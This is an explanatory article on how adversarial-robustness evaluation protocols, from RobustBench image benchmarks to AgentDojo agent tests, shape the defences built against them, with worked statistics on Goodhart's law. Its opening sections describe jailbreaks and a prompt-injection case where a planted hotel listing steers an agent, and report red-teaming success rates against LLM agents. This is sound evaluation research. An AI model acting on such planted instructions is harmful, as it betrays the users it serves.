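# How adversarial robustness evaluation protocols shape the defences developed against them

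## What a robustness evaluation specifies

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning system still works correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Research on the problem goes back at least to 2004 and grew quickly after 2013, when it became clear that neural networks for image recognition are easy to fool. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reported more than 3,000 papers on the subject. A robustness evaluation measures robustness as a number, and its protocol specifies the full test: the data, the attacker's powers, the attacks, the effort put into them, the scoring and the rules of entry. Two evaluators with different protocols can get very different numbers from the same system. People who build defences usually design them with such a number in mind.

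An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model produce a wrong output. The standard illustration of such an attack comes from image classification. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel of a photograph by the same tiny amount, each in the direction that would most increase the model's error. A person could not see the difference, but the model's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" in the example reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

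With language models, the attacker writes text. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. For example, if a railway company instructs its chatbot to discuss only timetables, a traveller who finds a wording that makes it write a birthday poem has carried out a trivial jailbreak. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in data that the model reads while working for its user. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation when one hotel's listing contains text instructing the model always to choose that hotel. The user has made an ordinary request and may never notice the planted instruction.

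### The threat model

An attack is a procedure that turns an ordinary input into one that should cause a failure. A defence is any change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to make attacks fail. Neither term means much without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) organises its taxonomy of attacks in nearly the same way. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because it makes claims of robustness falsifiable. Without one, either no experiment could contradict such a claim or almost any could.

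Attackers' goals differ. An attacker on an image classifier may accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or may want a particular one (a targeted attack). A malware writer wants only one kind of error, in which a malicious program is classified as harmless.

Image research mostly defines the attacker's capabilities by a perturbation set, the collection of changes that the protocol permits. The most common set lets each colour value in the picture change by at most $\varepsilon$, often 8/255, which is 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Researchers write this as $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ the altered one. They keep $\varepsilon$ small so that the correct label stays the same. Changes to malware can be of any size, provided it keeps its malicious behaviour. In a prompt injection, the attacker can write almost anything,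 but only in certain places.

The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the complete model, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attackers who see the model's probabilities, attackers who see only its final label, and attackers who must practise on a substitute model they train themselves. At every level of access, Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, provided it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

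The word "budget" has two uses in this literature. The perturbation budget is the size of the permitted change, $\varepsilon$ above, and is part of the threat model. The attack budget is the effort allowed to the attacker, measured in optimisation steps, queries, attempts or turns of conversation. Carlini and colleagues remark that few reasonable threat models would let an attacker compute 100 steps but not 1,000. A limit on steps therefore tends to reflect the evaluator's computing costs rather than a real limit on attackers.

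### The parts of a protocol

A protocol has seven parts, though papers often leave some of them unstated:

- the data, that is, the inputs or tasks on which the test runs;
- the threat model;
- the attack procedure: which attacks the evaluators run, and whether they fit them to the defence at hand;
- the attack budget;
- the scoring: what counts as a success, who or what judges it, and how results on many inputs combine into one figure;
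- the admission rules: which defences may enter, and what their developers must hand over;
- the defender's view: what developers know of all this beforehand, and what the defence may read while the test runs.

The table fills in the list for two widely used tests. RobustBench's best-known leaderboard covers image classifiers, and AgentDojo covers agents, meaning language models that use tools such as email or a banking interface on a user's behalf.

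| Part | RobustBench, CIFAR-10 leaderboard | AgentDojo, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Test pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes | 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office, Slack, travel, banking), which make 629 pairs with attackers' tasks |
| Threat model | Any wrong label counts; changes of up to 8/255 per colour value; white-box access | The attacker wants a specific action, such as a payment; may write only at marked places in emails, web pages or files; knowledge varies |
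| Attack procedure | AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks; outsiders may add others | Open to any attack that supplies text for the marked places; comes with a generic one |
| Attack budget | The suite's preset settings | One attempt per pair |
| Scoring | Share of pictures still classified correctly after every attack; accuracy on unaltered pictures | Attacker's success, and the agent's usefulness with and without attacks |
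| Admission rules | Limits on the type of model; a public paper; the trained model itself | Hardly any beyond a standard interface |
| Defender's view | Size of the permitted change and code of the attacks, both public | Tasks, tools and supplied attacks, all public |

The 629 pairs in the first row come from crossing each setting's user tasks with its attackers' tasks (40 × 6 in the office, 21 × 5 on Slack, 20 × 7 in travel, 16 × 9 in banking). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives over 900 combinations for the same benchmark, so two papers that both report results on AgentDojo may have run different tests.

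Changing a single part of the evaluation can overturn a result. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that assess financial risk, counts the attacks that flip a model's decision with a record that could really exist. On one public dataset, that count was 3.7 when the evaluators let the attack run freely and filtered out impossible records afterwards. It was 2,832.3 when they restricted the search to possible records throughout and let it change only the fields an attacker controls. The second procedure sounds stricter but produces a much stronger attack, presumably because the search no longer spends time on records that the filter would discard.

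The attack budget also affects the measured result. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* tested five malicious tasks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average attack success rate was 57% with one attempt per task and 80% with 25. A small budget can also make a particular defence look more effective than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared a retriever, the component of a search system that fetches documents, with a version that had undergone adversarial training, or training on attacked inputs. The training seemed to reduce the attacker's success much more against a search of at most 128 steps than against a wider search of up to 512 steps. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) avoids choosing an arbitrary budget by predicting how many attempts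 an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, such as 90%.

The last item on the list, what a defence may read during scoring, gets the least attention. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines it for a guardrail, a component meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests. With the same attack, prompts, defence and judge, the guardrail's measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four test conditions or in none. The result depended only on which text filled one internal slot, a problem that a stronger attack would not have revealed.

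Some protocols fit neither column of the table. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people attacked 13 models using whatever methods they could think of. They made over 250,000 attempts, and every model failed at least once. Scoring each model as "broken or not" would give all 13 the same result, even though the number of successful attacks differed sharply from model to model.

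Evaluators of language models have more to specify than evaluators of image classifiers. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the attacks are in natural language and that whether a response counts as a failure depends on context. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports state the harmful outcomes, how useful the system remains, how often it refuses harmless requests, whether the attack adapted to the defence, the number of attempts and turns, how the judge was validated, the extra computation required and the exact model version.

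### True and measured robust accuracy

For an image classifier $f$, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that $f$ classifies correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Let $(x,y)$ be a picture and its correct label from the data distribution $D$, and let $\Delta$ be the perturbation set. Then

$$
\mathrm{RA}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big].
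$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum is 0 if any permitted change fools the classifier, and the expectation averages this worst outcome over inputs. Carlini and colleagues write the same quantity with a loss in place of the indicator, as the expected largest loss within the permitted distance.

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of realistic size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of 8/255 leaves up to 17 settings for each, so the number of permitted images can have more than 3,700 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random draws.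 A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

What evaluators do instead is run attacks $a_1,\dots,a_k$ on $N$ test pictures and count the survivors:

$$
\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{j\le k}\ \mathbf{1}\{f(a_j(x_i))=y_i\}.
$$

The minimum is inside the sum, so a picture counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack breaks 30 pictures out of 100 and another breaks 30 different ones. Robust accuracy would be 70% against either attack alone, but the formula gives 40%.

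The measured value is an upper bound on the true one for a simple reason. Every attacked picture $a_j(x_i)$ is one of the permitted pictures over which the true minimum ranges, and a minimum over a few of them can never be lower than the minimum over all. An attack that misses a weakness leaves the score too high, and no attack that stays within the rules can push it too low. The bound does assume the same inputs on both sides. Measured on a sample, the figure also carries ordinary sampling error, half a percentage point or so for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. An attack that uses larger changes than the defence claimed to withstand has no bearing on the number, although Carlini and colleagues think such results worth having. (Proofs can bound robust accuracy from below, usually much less tightly.)

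In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain that average error on fresh test data is an unbiased estimate, too high or too low only by chance, whereas error under a particular attack can be systematically too low, which makes the model look safer than it is. They call the gap between the true and the measured risk the model's obscurity to that attack. When they re-tested PixelDefend, which had scored 75% in its original evaluation, a better attack reduced its score to below 10%.

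The same argument applies to language models, except that the usual score is the attack success rate, so the measured value is a lower bound rather than an upper bound. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the perturbation set with a family of admissible attacks and defines the goal as the worst expected damage over that family. A measured rate can be a valid lower bound and still be far below the true rate. In NIST's work on the Sonnet agent, the strongest attack that came with the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks that a team wrote for this model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had not practised on. Gaps of this size may well be common, because *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that language-model research lacks the clean definitions and strong optimisation attacks of the image field and depends more on experts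 who write attacks by hand.

### Two ways in which a protocol shapes defences

An evaluation protocol influences how developers design defences. Developers who know that the test will permit changes of 8/255 can train on pictures with changes of 8/255, and RobustBench deliberately matches its threat models to those used in training. Croce and colleagues report that the best RobustBench entries were all variants of adversarial training. This is legitimate, since a benchmark is meant to provide a shared target. But developers can raise the score either by making the classifier harder to fool or by making the fooling inputs harder for the particular attack to find, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against testing a defence only with the attack that its developers used in training, even if that attack is reputed to be the strongest available.

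A protocol also affects which defences are published, adopted and deployed, because reviewers, researchers and companies choose partly on measured robustness. It can therefore favour a defence whose developers never tuned it to the test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen of the defences they examined, each of which had passed review at a leading machine-learning conference. Carlini and colleagues estimated that there was only one re-evaluation paper for every ten defence papers. By 2021, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), AutoAttack dominated most robustness evaluations in the recent literature, so a single choice of attacks influenced which defences looked good across much of the field. In *FraudBench*, switching protocols changed whether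 a neural network, a decision-tree model or a combination of models came out as the one to deploy.

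## Why choosing defences by score can reward weak measurement

A conference, a company or a leaderboard that has to choose among defences will usually prefer the one with the highest measured robust accuracy. Write this score as

$$M = R + G,$$

where $R$ is the defence's true robust accuracy and $G$ is the overestimate, which comes from failures that the protocol's attacks did not find. Raising either term raises $M$, so a defence can gain points without becoming any harder to fool. How much damage this does to the choice depends on how much $G$ differs from one defence to the next.

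### What one point of score is worth

Take a large pool of candidate defences in which $R$ averages 30% and $G$ averages 20 points. Let $R$ vary between defences with a standard deviation of 5 points and $G$ with a standard deviation of 10, and let the two vary independently. Suppose also that both are roughly normal (bell-shaped), which is an idealisation, because an overestimate cannot be negative. The best guess at a defence's robustness, given its score, is then

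$$
\mathbb{E}[R\mid M]=30+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(G)}\,(M-50),\qquad \frac{25}{25+100}=0.2 .
$$

One extra point of score $M$ predicts 0.2 points of robustness and 0.8 points of overestimate. If the standard deviation of the overestimate $G$ is 2 instead of 10, an extra point of score predicts 25/29, or about 0.86, points of robustness.

The effect on the top-scoring defence is larger than these fractions may suggest. Among 100 such defences, the most robust would have a true robust accuracy of about 43%. With the wide spread in $G$, the top scorer would score about 78% on average and have a true robust accuracy of about 36%. With the narrow spread, it would score about 64% and have a true robust accuracy of about 42%, so choosing by score would lose almost nothing. The average overestimate is 20 points in both cases. If an evaluation overestimates every defence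 equally, its figures are misleading but the top scorers are still good defences. Choosing by score goes wrong when the evaluation overestimates some defences much more than others.

The defences that Uesato and colleagues re-tested differed greatly in how much their original scores overstated their robustness. On CIFAR-10, anyone choosing by score would have preferred PixelDefend, at 75%, to adversarial training, at 47%. Under a better attack, PixelDefend's score fell sharply while that of adversarial training hardly changed. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, three defences had scored 75%, 36% and 15%. A stronger attack reduced all three to less than 1%, so almost all of the difference between their scores was due to overestimation.

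### Training, tuning and publication

Defences are selected by score at several stages. Each selection can cause overfitting to the protocol, meaning a gain in score that disappears under an equally legitimate test of the same threat.

Training can fit a defence to the particular attack used to evaluate it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that any attack that ignores the defender's model draws its inputs from a fixed distribution. The defender can sample from that distribution and train the model on the samples, or train a detector to recognise them, and so do better against this attack without necessarily doing better against any other. An attack that computes its changes from the model's own parameters leaves no fixed distribution to learn, although a model can still become hard for one particular search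 method to attack.

Developers also try many versions of a defence and keep the one that scores best. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) openly reports a mild case. Robust accuracy on new pictures tends to decline late in adversarial training, so the researchers decided when to stop by measuring it on the test set under a seven-step attack. They noted that this attack was significantly weaker than those in their final evaluation. The stronger final attacks give some protection against adaptation to the seven-step attack, but the researchers chose and scored the model on the same pictures.

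In ordinary machine learning, tuning of this kind often does no harm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for good training settings and found no overtuning in about 60% of them. Overtuning means that a search ends with worse settings because they happened to score well. Scoring each candidate on many splits of the data, rather than on a single held-out portion, reduced the problem substantially. This is what we would expect from the worked example, since averaging over splits makes the error in the score vary less between candidates.

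Publication adds a further round of selection, which no single developer controls. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) remarks that researchers presumably report only the best of the many models they tried on a test set, and that other researchers then take inspiration from the published ones. Suppose fifty groups each test one defence once and report the result honestly. The few highest scores will still tend to be unusually large overestimates, and readers will hear about and build on those defences. Croce and colleagues had a related worry that their own benchmark would lead new defences to adapt too closely to AutoAttack.

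### Goodhart's law

Social scientists call the general problem Goodhart's law. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gilmer and colleagues regard adversarial robustness itself as an instance of the law, presumably because an attacker treats the classifier's output as a target and optimises the input against it.

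Goodhart's law does not specify how bad the outcome will be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that this depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how quickly very large discrepancies become rare. In most of their cases, the discrepancy is independent of the goal. They select a smaller and smaller share of top-scoring candidates and track how the goal changes. Under the weak form of Goodhart's law, stricter selection eventually stops helping, while under the strong form it makes the outcome worse.

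Comparing two defences with true robust accuracies of 30% and 40% shows the role of the tail. The table gives the advantage of the more robust defence, meaning how many times more likely it is to reach a given score, for three possible distributions of the overestimate.

| Distribution of $G$ | Advantage at a score of 60% | Advantage at a score of 90% | Average robustness as the bar keeps rising |
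|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 20, standard deviation 10 | 3.2 times | 43 times | Keeps rising |
| Exponential, mean 10 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | Levels off |
| Power law, chance of exceeding $x$ proportional to $x^{-2.5}$ | 2.8 times | 1.6 times | Rises, then falls back |

The three cases look alike at a bar of 60% but differ at 90%, because an overestimate of at least 60 points is 43 times rarer than one of at least 50 under a normal distribution, but only 1.6 times rarer under the power law. Under the power law, real robustness therefore matters less and less for clearing the bar as the bar rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that in their power-law case with a bounded goal, the average goal rises at first as selection tightens, then drops sharply to where it would have been with no selection, so the gains from moderate selection are lost. For thick tails, they suggest that even a measure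 with a correlation of 0.99 to the goal does not justify selecting more narrowly than the top 14%, and that selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

These results apply only loosely to robust accuracy, which stops at 100% and therefore has no infinite tail. But the ceiling creates a difficulty of its own, because it ties $G$ to $R$. A defence with a true robust accuracy of 70% can have an overestimate of at most 30 points, while a defence with no robustness can have one of 100. When $R$ and $G$ are not independent, the fraction in the worked example becomes

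$$
\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(G)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)} .
$$

With the original standard deviations of 5 and 10, a correlation of −0.5 between $R$ and $G$ makes this zero, so the score carries no information about robustness. A correlation of −0.8 makes it −0.33, so higher-scoring defences are on average less robust. It is unclear how strong the dependence is among real defences.

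Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same fraction for normal variables under very strict selection. They describe negative covariance as favourable to the goal, but they assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. With 5 for the goal and 10 for the discrepancy, that assumption fails and the covariance has the opposite effect. They call the normal case benign, meaning that the correlation between measure and goal fades among top scorers but the goal still improves. In another of their cases, large discrepancies occur with low values of the goal. Selecting by the measure then drives the goal towards its minimum, and does so faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, so a light tail does not guarantee safety when the goal and the discrepancy are dependent.

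Selecting only the highest-scoring defences can lower average robustness, even without an unusual distribution of scores. Suppose that 95 of 100 defences have a true robust accuracy of about 45% and score around 50%, while the other five have almost no robustness and score 75%. The top 50 by score then have an average robust accuracy of about 40%, while the top five have almost no robustness.

### Ordinary accuracy on reused test sets

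Ordinary image classification offers a test of whether selection by score is always so harmful. For almost a decade, researchers compared classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, and they commonly tuned their models on those images too. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains why this is a concern in theory. If researchers fix $k$ models in advance and test them all on $n$ examples, the largest error in any score is of the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. If they choose each model in the light of earlier scores, the guarantee becomes exponentially worse in $k$ and is worthless once $k$ reaches $n$. For 1,000 models and 10,000 images, ignoring constants, the error bound rises from about 3 percentage points to about 32. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle contests as clear evidence that such overfitting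 happens in practice.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), the best-known test of whether later models owe their lead to tuning on a reused test set, found little sign of it. The study built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures, with the same picture sources and similar labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models dropped less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old pictures came with a gain of 1.69 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, when it should have come with less than a point if later models owed their lead to tuning.

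Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. To test this on ImageNet, they drew three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled pictures, varying only how many labellers had to agree that a picture belonged to its class. Average accuracy ranged from 12 points below the original figure to 2 points above it. They could not rule out that tuning had lowered every model's accuracy on new pictures by the same amount. That would not affect the choice between models, just as overestimating every defence equally would not affect the choice between defences.

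Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the question of harder pictures by using Kaggle's records. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see during the contest, and a private part, whose scores appear only at the end. The division is usually random, so any systematic difference between the two scores points to overfitting. Across 120 competitions with at least 1,000 entries each, the scores agreed closely. Even among the top entries, overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or a non-random division, as in a contest that split brain recordings by person. The earlier, gloomier view of Kaggle may come partly from changes in rank between the two parts, which chance alone can produce when many entries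 have nearly equal scores.

This evidence seems strong for ordinary accuracy, and later work supports it. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared many models on the original CIFAR-10 images and on two newly collected sets, and a straight line fitted the results almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.99). The explanations are less certain. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers evaluate only a narrow class of models, trained in similar ways and prone to similar errors, so the models differ too little for selection by score to have much effect. They also mention that researchers may, in practice, limit how much feedback they take from the test set. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that having many possible labels makes it harder to fit a test set by trial and error.

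### Why a worst case can behave differently

Does the same reassurance extend to robust accuracy? A robustness score can be wrong for two separate reasons, which become visible once the sample of test pictures enters the formula. Let $M_D$ be the accuracy a defence would have if evaluators ran the same attacks on every picture in the underlying distribution. Then

$$
M-R=\underbrace{(M-M_D)}_{\text{limited sample of pictures}}+\underbrace{(M_D-R)}_{\text{limited attacks}} .
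$$

Ordinary accuracy has only the sampling term, and the studies of reused test sets measured only that. Theory gives some reason to expect the sampling term to behave similarly under attack. In *Characterization of Overfitting in Robust Multiclass Classification*, Xu and Liu (2023) bound how much someone could inflate robust accuracy on a test set by submitting $k$ classifiers and learning the robust accuracy of each. With $n$ pictures and $m$ classes, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the possible gain is at most of the order of $\sqrt{k/(mn)}$ while $k$ is below about $n/m$, and $k/n$ beyond that. These upper bounds match the best known ones for ordinary accuracy. But Xu and Liu assume that every query returns the exact robust accuracy, which no evaluator can compute for a realistic network. Their result therefore suggests that measuring worst-case accuracy does not by itself make scores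 inflate faster when a test set is reused; the additional danger comes from the attacks used to estimate that accuracy.

The term for limited attacks does not shrink as the test set grows. If an attack fails because a defence obstructs its search, it will go on failing on ten million pictures, and it will fail equally on pictures collected yesterday. A replication in the manner of Recht and colleagues, with fresh pictures and the old attack, could find excellent agreement between old and new scores while every one of them was far too high. (They did re-test one adversarially trained model, which fell almost exactly on the line formed by the others, but they measured its accuracy on unaltered pictures.)

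Recht and colleagues argue that repeated testing becomes a problem only when researchers can choose among models whose test scores differ significantly from their real accuracy. Classifiers trained by standard methods are a narrow class that rarely offers this choice, but defences do offer it because developers can add random noise, filters or other components that interfere with an attack. The overestimates that Uesato and colleagues found ranged from nearly nothing to 75 points.

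By mid-2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, three re-evaluation papers had found 18 proposed defences less robust than their developers had reported. Researchers trying to break defences probably begin with the ones they doubt, so these cases can't be used to estimate how widely $G$ varies across the literature. An extra point of score could correspond to roughly 0.2 points of robustness or roughly 0.86, depending on how much $G$ varies relative to $R$.

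## The set of permitted changes to an image

Even an exact measurement of robust accuracy would show only how a classifier behaves under the changes in the perturbation set $\Delta$. The choice of $\Delta$ also affects the defence, because adversarial training, the most successful kind of defence for images, fits the classifier to images altered by changes in $\Delta$.

### The perturbation set inside the defence

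Adversarial training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$
\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].
$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, which grows as the classifier's prediction gets worse. The inner maximum represents an attacker who picks the worst permitted change to each picture, and the outer minimum represents a developer who adjusts the parameters so that even this change does little harm. The formula for robust accuracy has the same structure and the same $\Delta$, except that training replaces the right-or-wrong indicator with a smooth loss that gradient methods can reduce. Developers can therefore use the protocol's limit on $\delta$ directly in the training code.

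Like evaluators, developers have to approximate the worst case with an attack. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used ten attack steps per picture for this kind of change on CIFAR-10. Each step moves the colour values slightly in the direction that raises the loss and pulls back any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. The training program then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. (Training on weak attacks gives no robustness.)

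### Three ways to measure a change

A norm measures the size of a change to a whole image as a single number. The example below compares two changes to a tiny image with four colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Norm | How to compute it | Add 8 to all four values | Add 32 to one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | Largest single change | 8 | 32 |
| $L_2$ | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 16 | 32 |
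| $L_1$ | Sum of all changes | 32 | 32 |

An $L_\infty$ limit of 8 permits the first change and forbids the second, while an $L_1$ limit of 32 permits both. Roughly speaking, $L_\infty$ limits allow faint changes everywhere and $L_1$ limits allow strong changes in a few places.

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255 and an $L_1$ limit of 2000/255. Under the $L_1$ limit, an attacker can turn two black pixels white, which the $L_\infty$ limit does not allow. But an attacker who spreads the $L_1$ total evenly over all 3,072 colour values can change each by less than 1/255, whereas the $L_\infty$ limit allows every value to change by 4/255. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to the other.

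### Training on one set and testing on another

The table shows how Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 models performed on 1,000 test images. In the last column, the attacker could choose the more damaging kind of change for each image.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | $L_\infty$ attacks | $L_1$ attacks | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On $L_\infty$ attacks | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
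| On $L_1$ attacks | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| On the stronger of the two for each picture | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

An $L_\infty$ protocol would rank the second model highest, although it loses most of its robustness under $L_1$ attacks. The model trained on $L_1$ attacks keeps much more of its robustness under $L_\infty$ attacks. Joint training does best overall, but falls about five points short of the 66.2% that a single model would reach if it matched both specialists.

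Joint training enlarges $\Delta$, but attackers can still use changes outside it. Tramèr and Boneh trained another CIFAR-10 model on $L_\infty$ changes and on small rotations and shifts. It scored 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind of change per image, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine a reduced amount of both.

How the limit gets into a defence is easiest to see on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Most MNIST pixels are almost pure black (0) or white (1), and the usual $L_\infty$ limit is 0.3. Tramèr and Boneh's $L_\infty$-trained model scored 91.1% under $L_\infty$ attacks but only 12.1% under $L_1$ and 11.3% under $L_2$ attacks, roughly the same as an undefended model. Training had in effect copied the protocol's limit into the weights of the first layer, where they found filters that respond only when a pixel is brighter than a threshold of about 0.3 or 0.7.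 An attacker who obeys the 0.3 limit can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so these filters almost never switch on or off. An $L_1$ or $L_2$ attacker can push a few pixels across the thresholds.

Tramèr and Boneh consider it "somewhat unfair" to call this overfitting to the protocol, since the model does what its developers trained it to do, and they suspect that the trade-off may be unavoidable. They are right if the threat is a change of at most 0.3 per pixel. But when a paper presents that limit as a stand-in for any change too slight for people to notice, a different norm is an equally legitimate test of the threat, and most of the gain disappears under that test.

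Their argument that the trade-off may be unavoidable rests on a proof for a simple artificial task with two equally likely labels, plus and minus. Each input has one strong feature, which usually matches the label, and many weak features, which are only slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of their sum matches the label about 98% of the time. An $L_\infty$ attacker who may change every feature by 0.04 can shift the means of all the weak features to favour the wrong label, but can hardly affect the strong feature. An $L_1$ attacker who may change the features by a total of 2 can reverse the strong feature but hardly change the sum of the weak ones.

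An input whose strong feature points to plus and whose weak features lean towards minus could be a plus example after the $L_\infty$ attack or a minus example after the $L_1$ attack. The two cases have exactly the same distribution, so any answer is wrong in one of them. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, no better than always giving the same answer. Real pictures have a richer mix of features, and the 61.1% in the table suggests the conflict on CIFAR-10 is only partial.

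### Attacks that developers did not foresee

Joint training assumes that developers know all the attacks in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) distinguishes this setting from the problem of unforeseen attacks, which Kang, Sun and colleagues studied in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). Using a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they tested models on six attacks that $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ training does not cover: $L_1$ changes, elastic warping, changes to the image's JPEG-compressed form, and fog, snow and striped noise that the attacker optimises against the model.

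For each attack, they added up a model's accuracy at six attack sizes and divided by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training on that same attack had achieved. Multiplied by 100, this gives a score on which 100 means about as good as a specialist. These are their results for models trained with different $L_\infty$ limits:

| $L_\infty$ limit in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score under $L_\infty$ attacks | Mean score under the six other attacks |
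|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

$L_\infty$ training with a limit of up to 4/255 also helps against attacks not used in training, but beyond 8/255 it hurts. Someone choosing by the $L_\infty$ score would take the model trained at 16/255, which scores barely higher on the six other attacks than the one trained at 2/255 and has lost 11 points of accuracy on unaltered images. Training on $L_2$ changes instead gave a mean score of up to 50.7 on the six attacks. Training on both norms raised this only to 50.9 and took twice as much computation.

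An $L_\infty$ protocol can also make a useful defence look weak. AugMix trains a classifier on pictures that combine random, non-adversarial alterations. It raised one standard network's mean score on the six attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The network's $L_\infty$ score rose only from 2.7 to 6.1, so a leaderboard based on that norm would give developers little reason to pursue the method.

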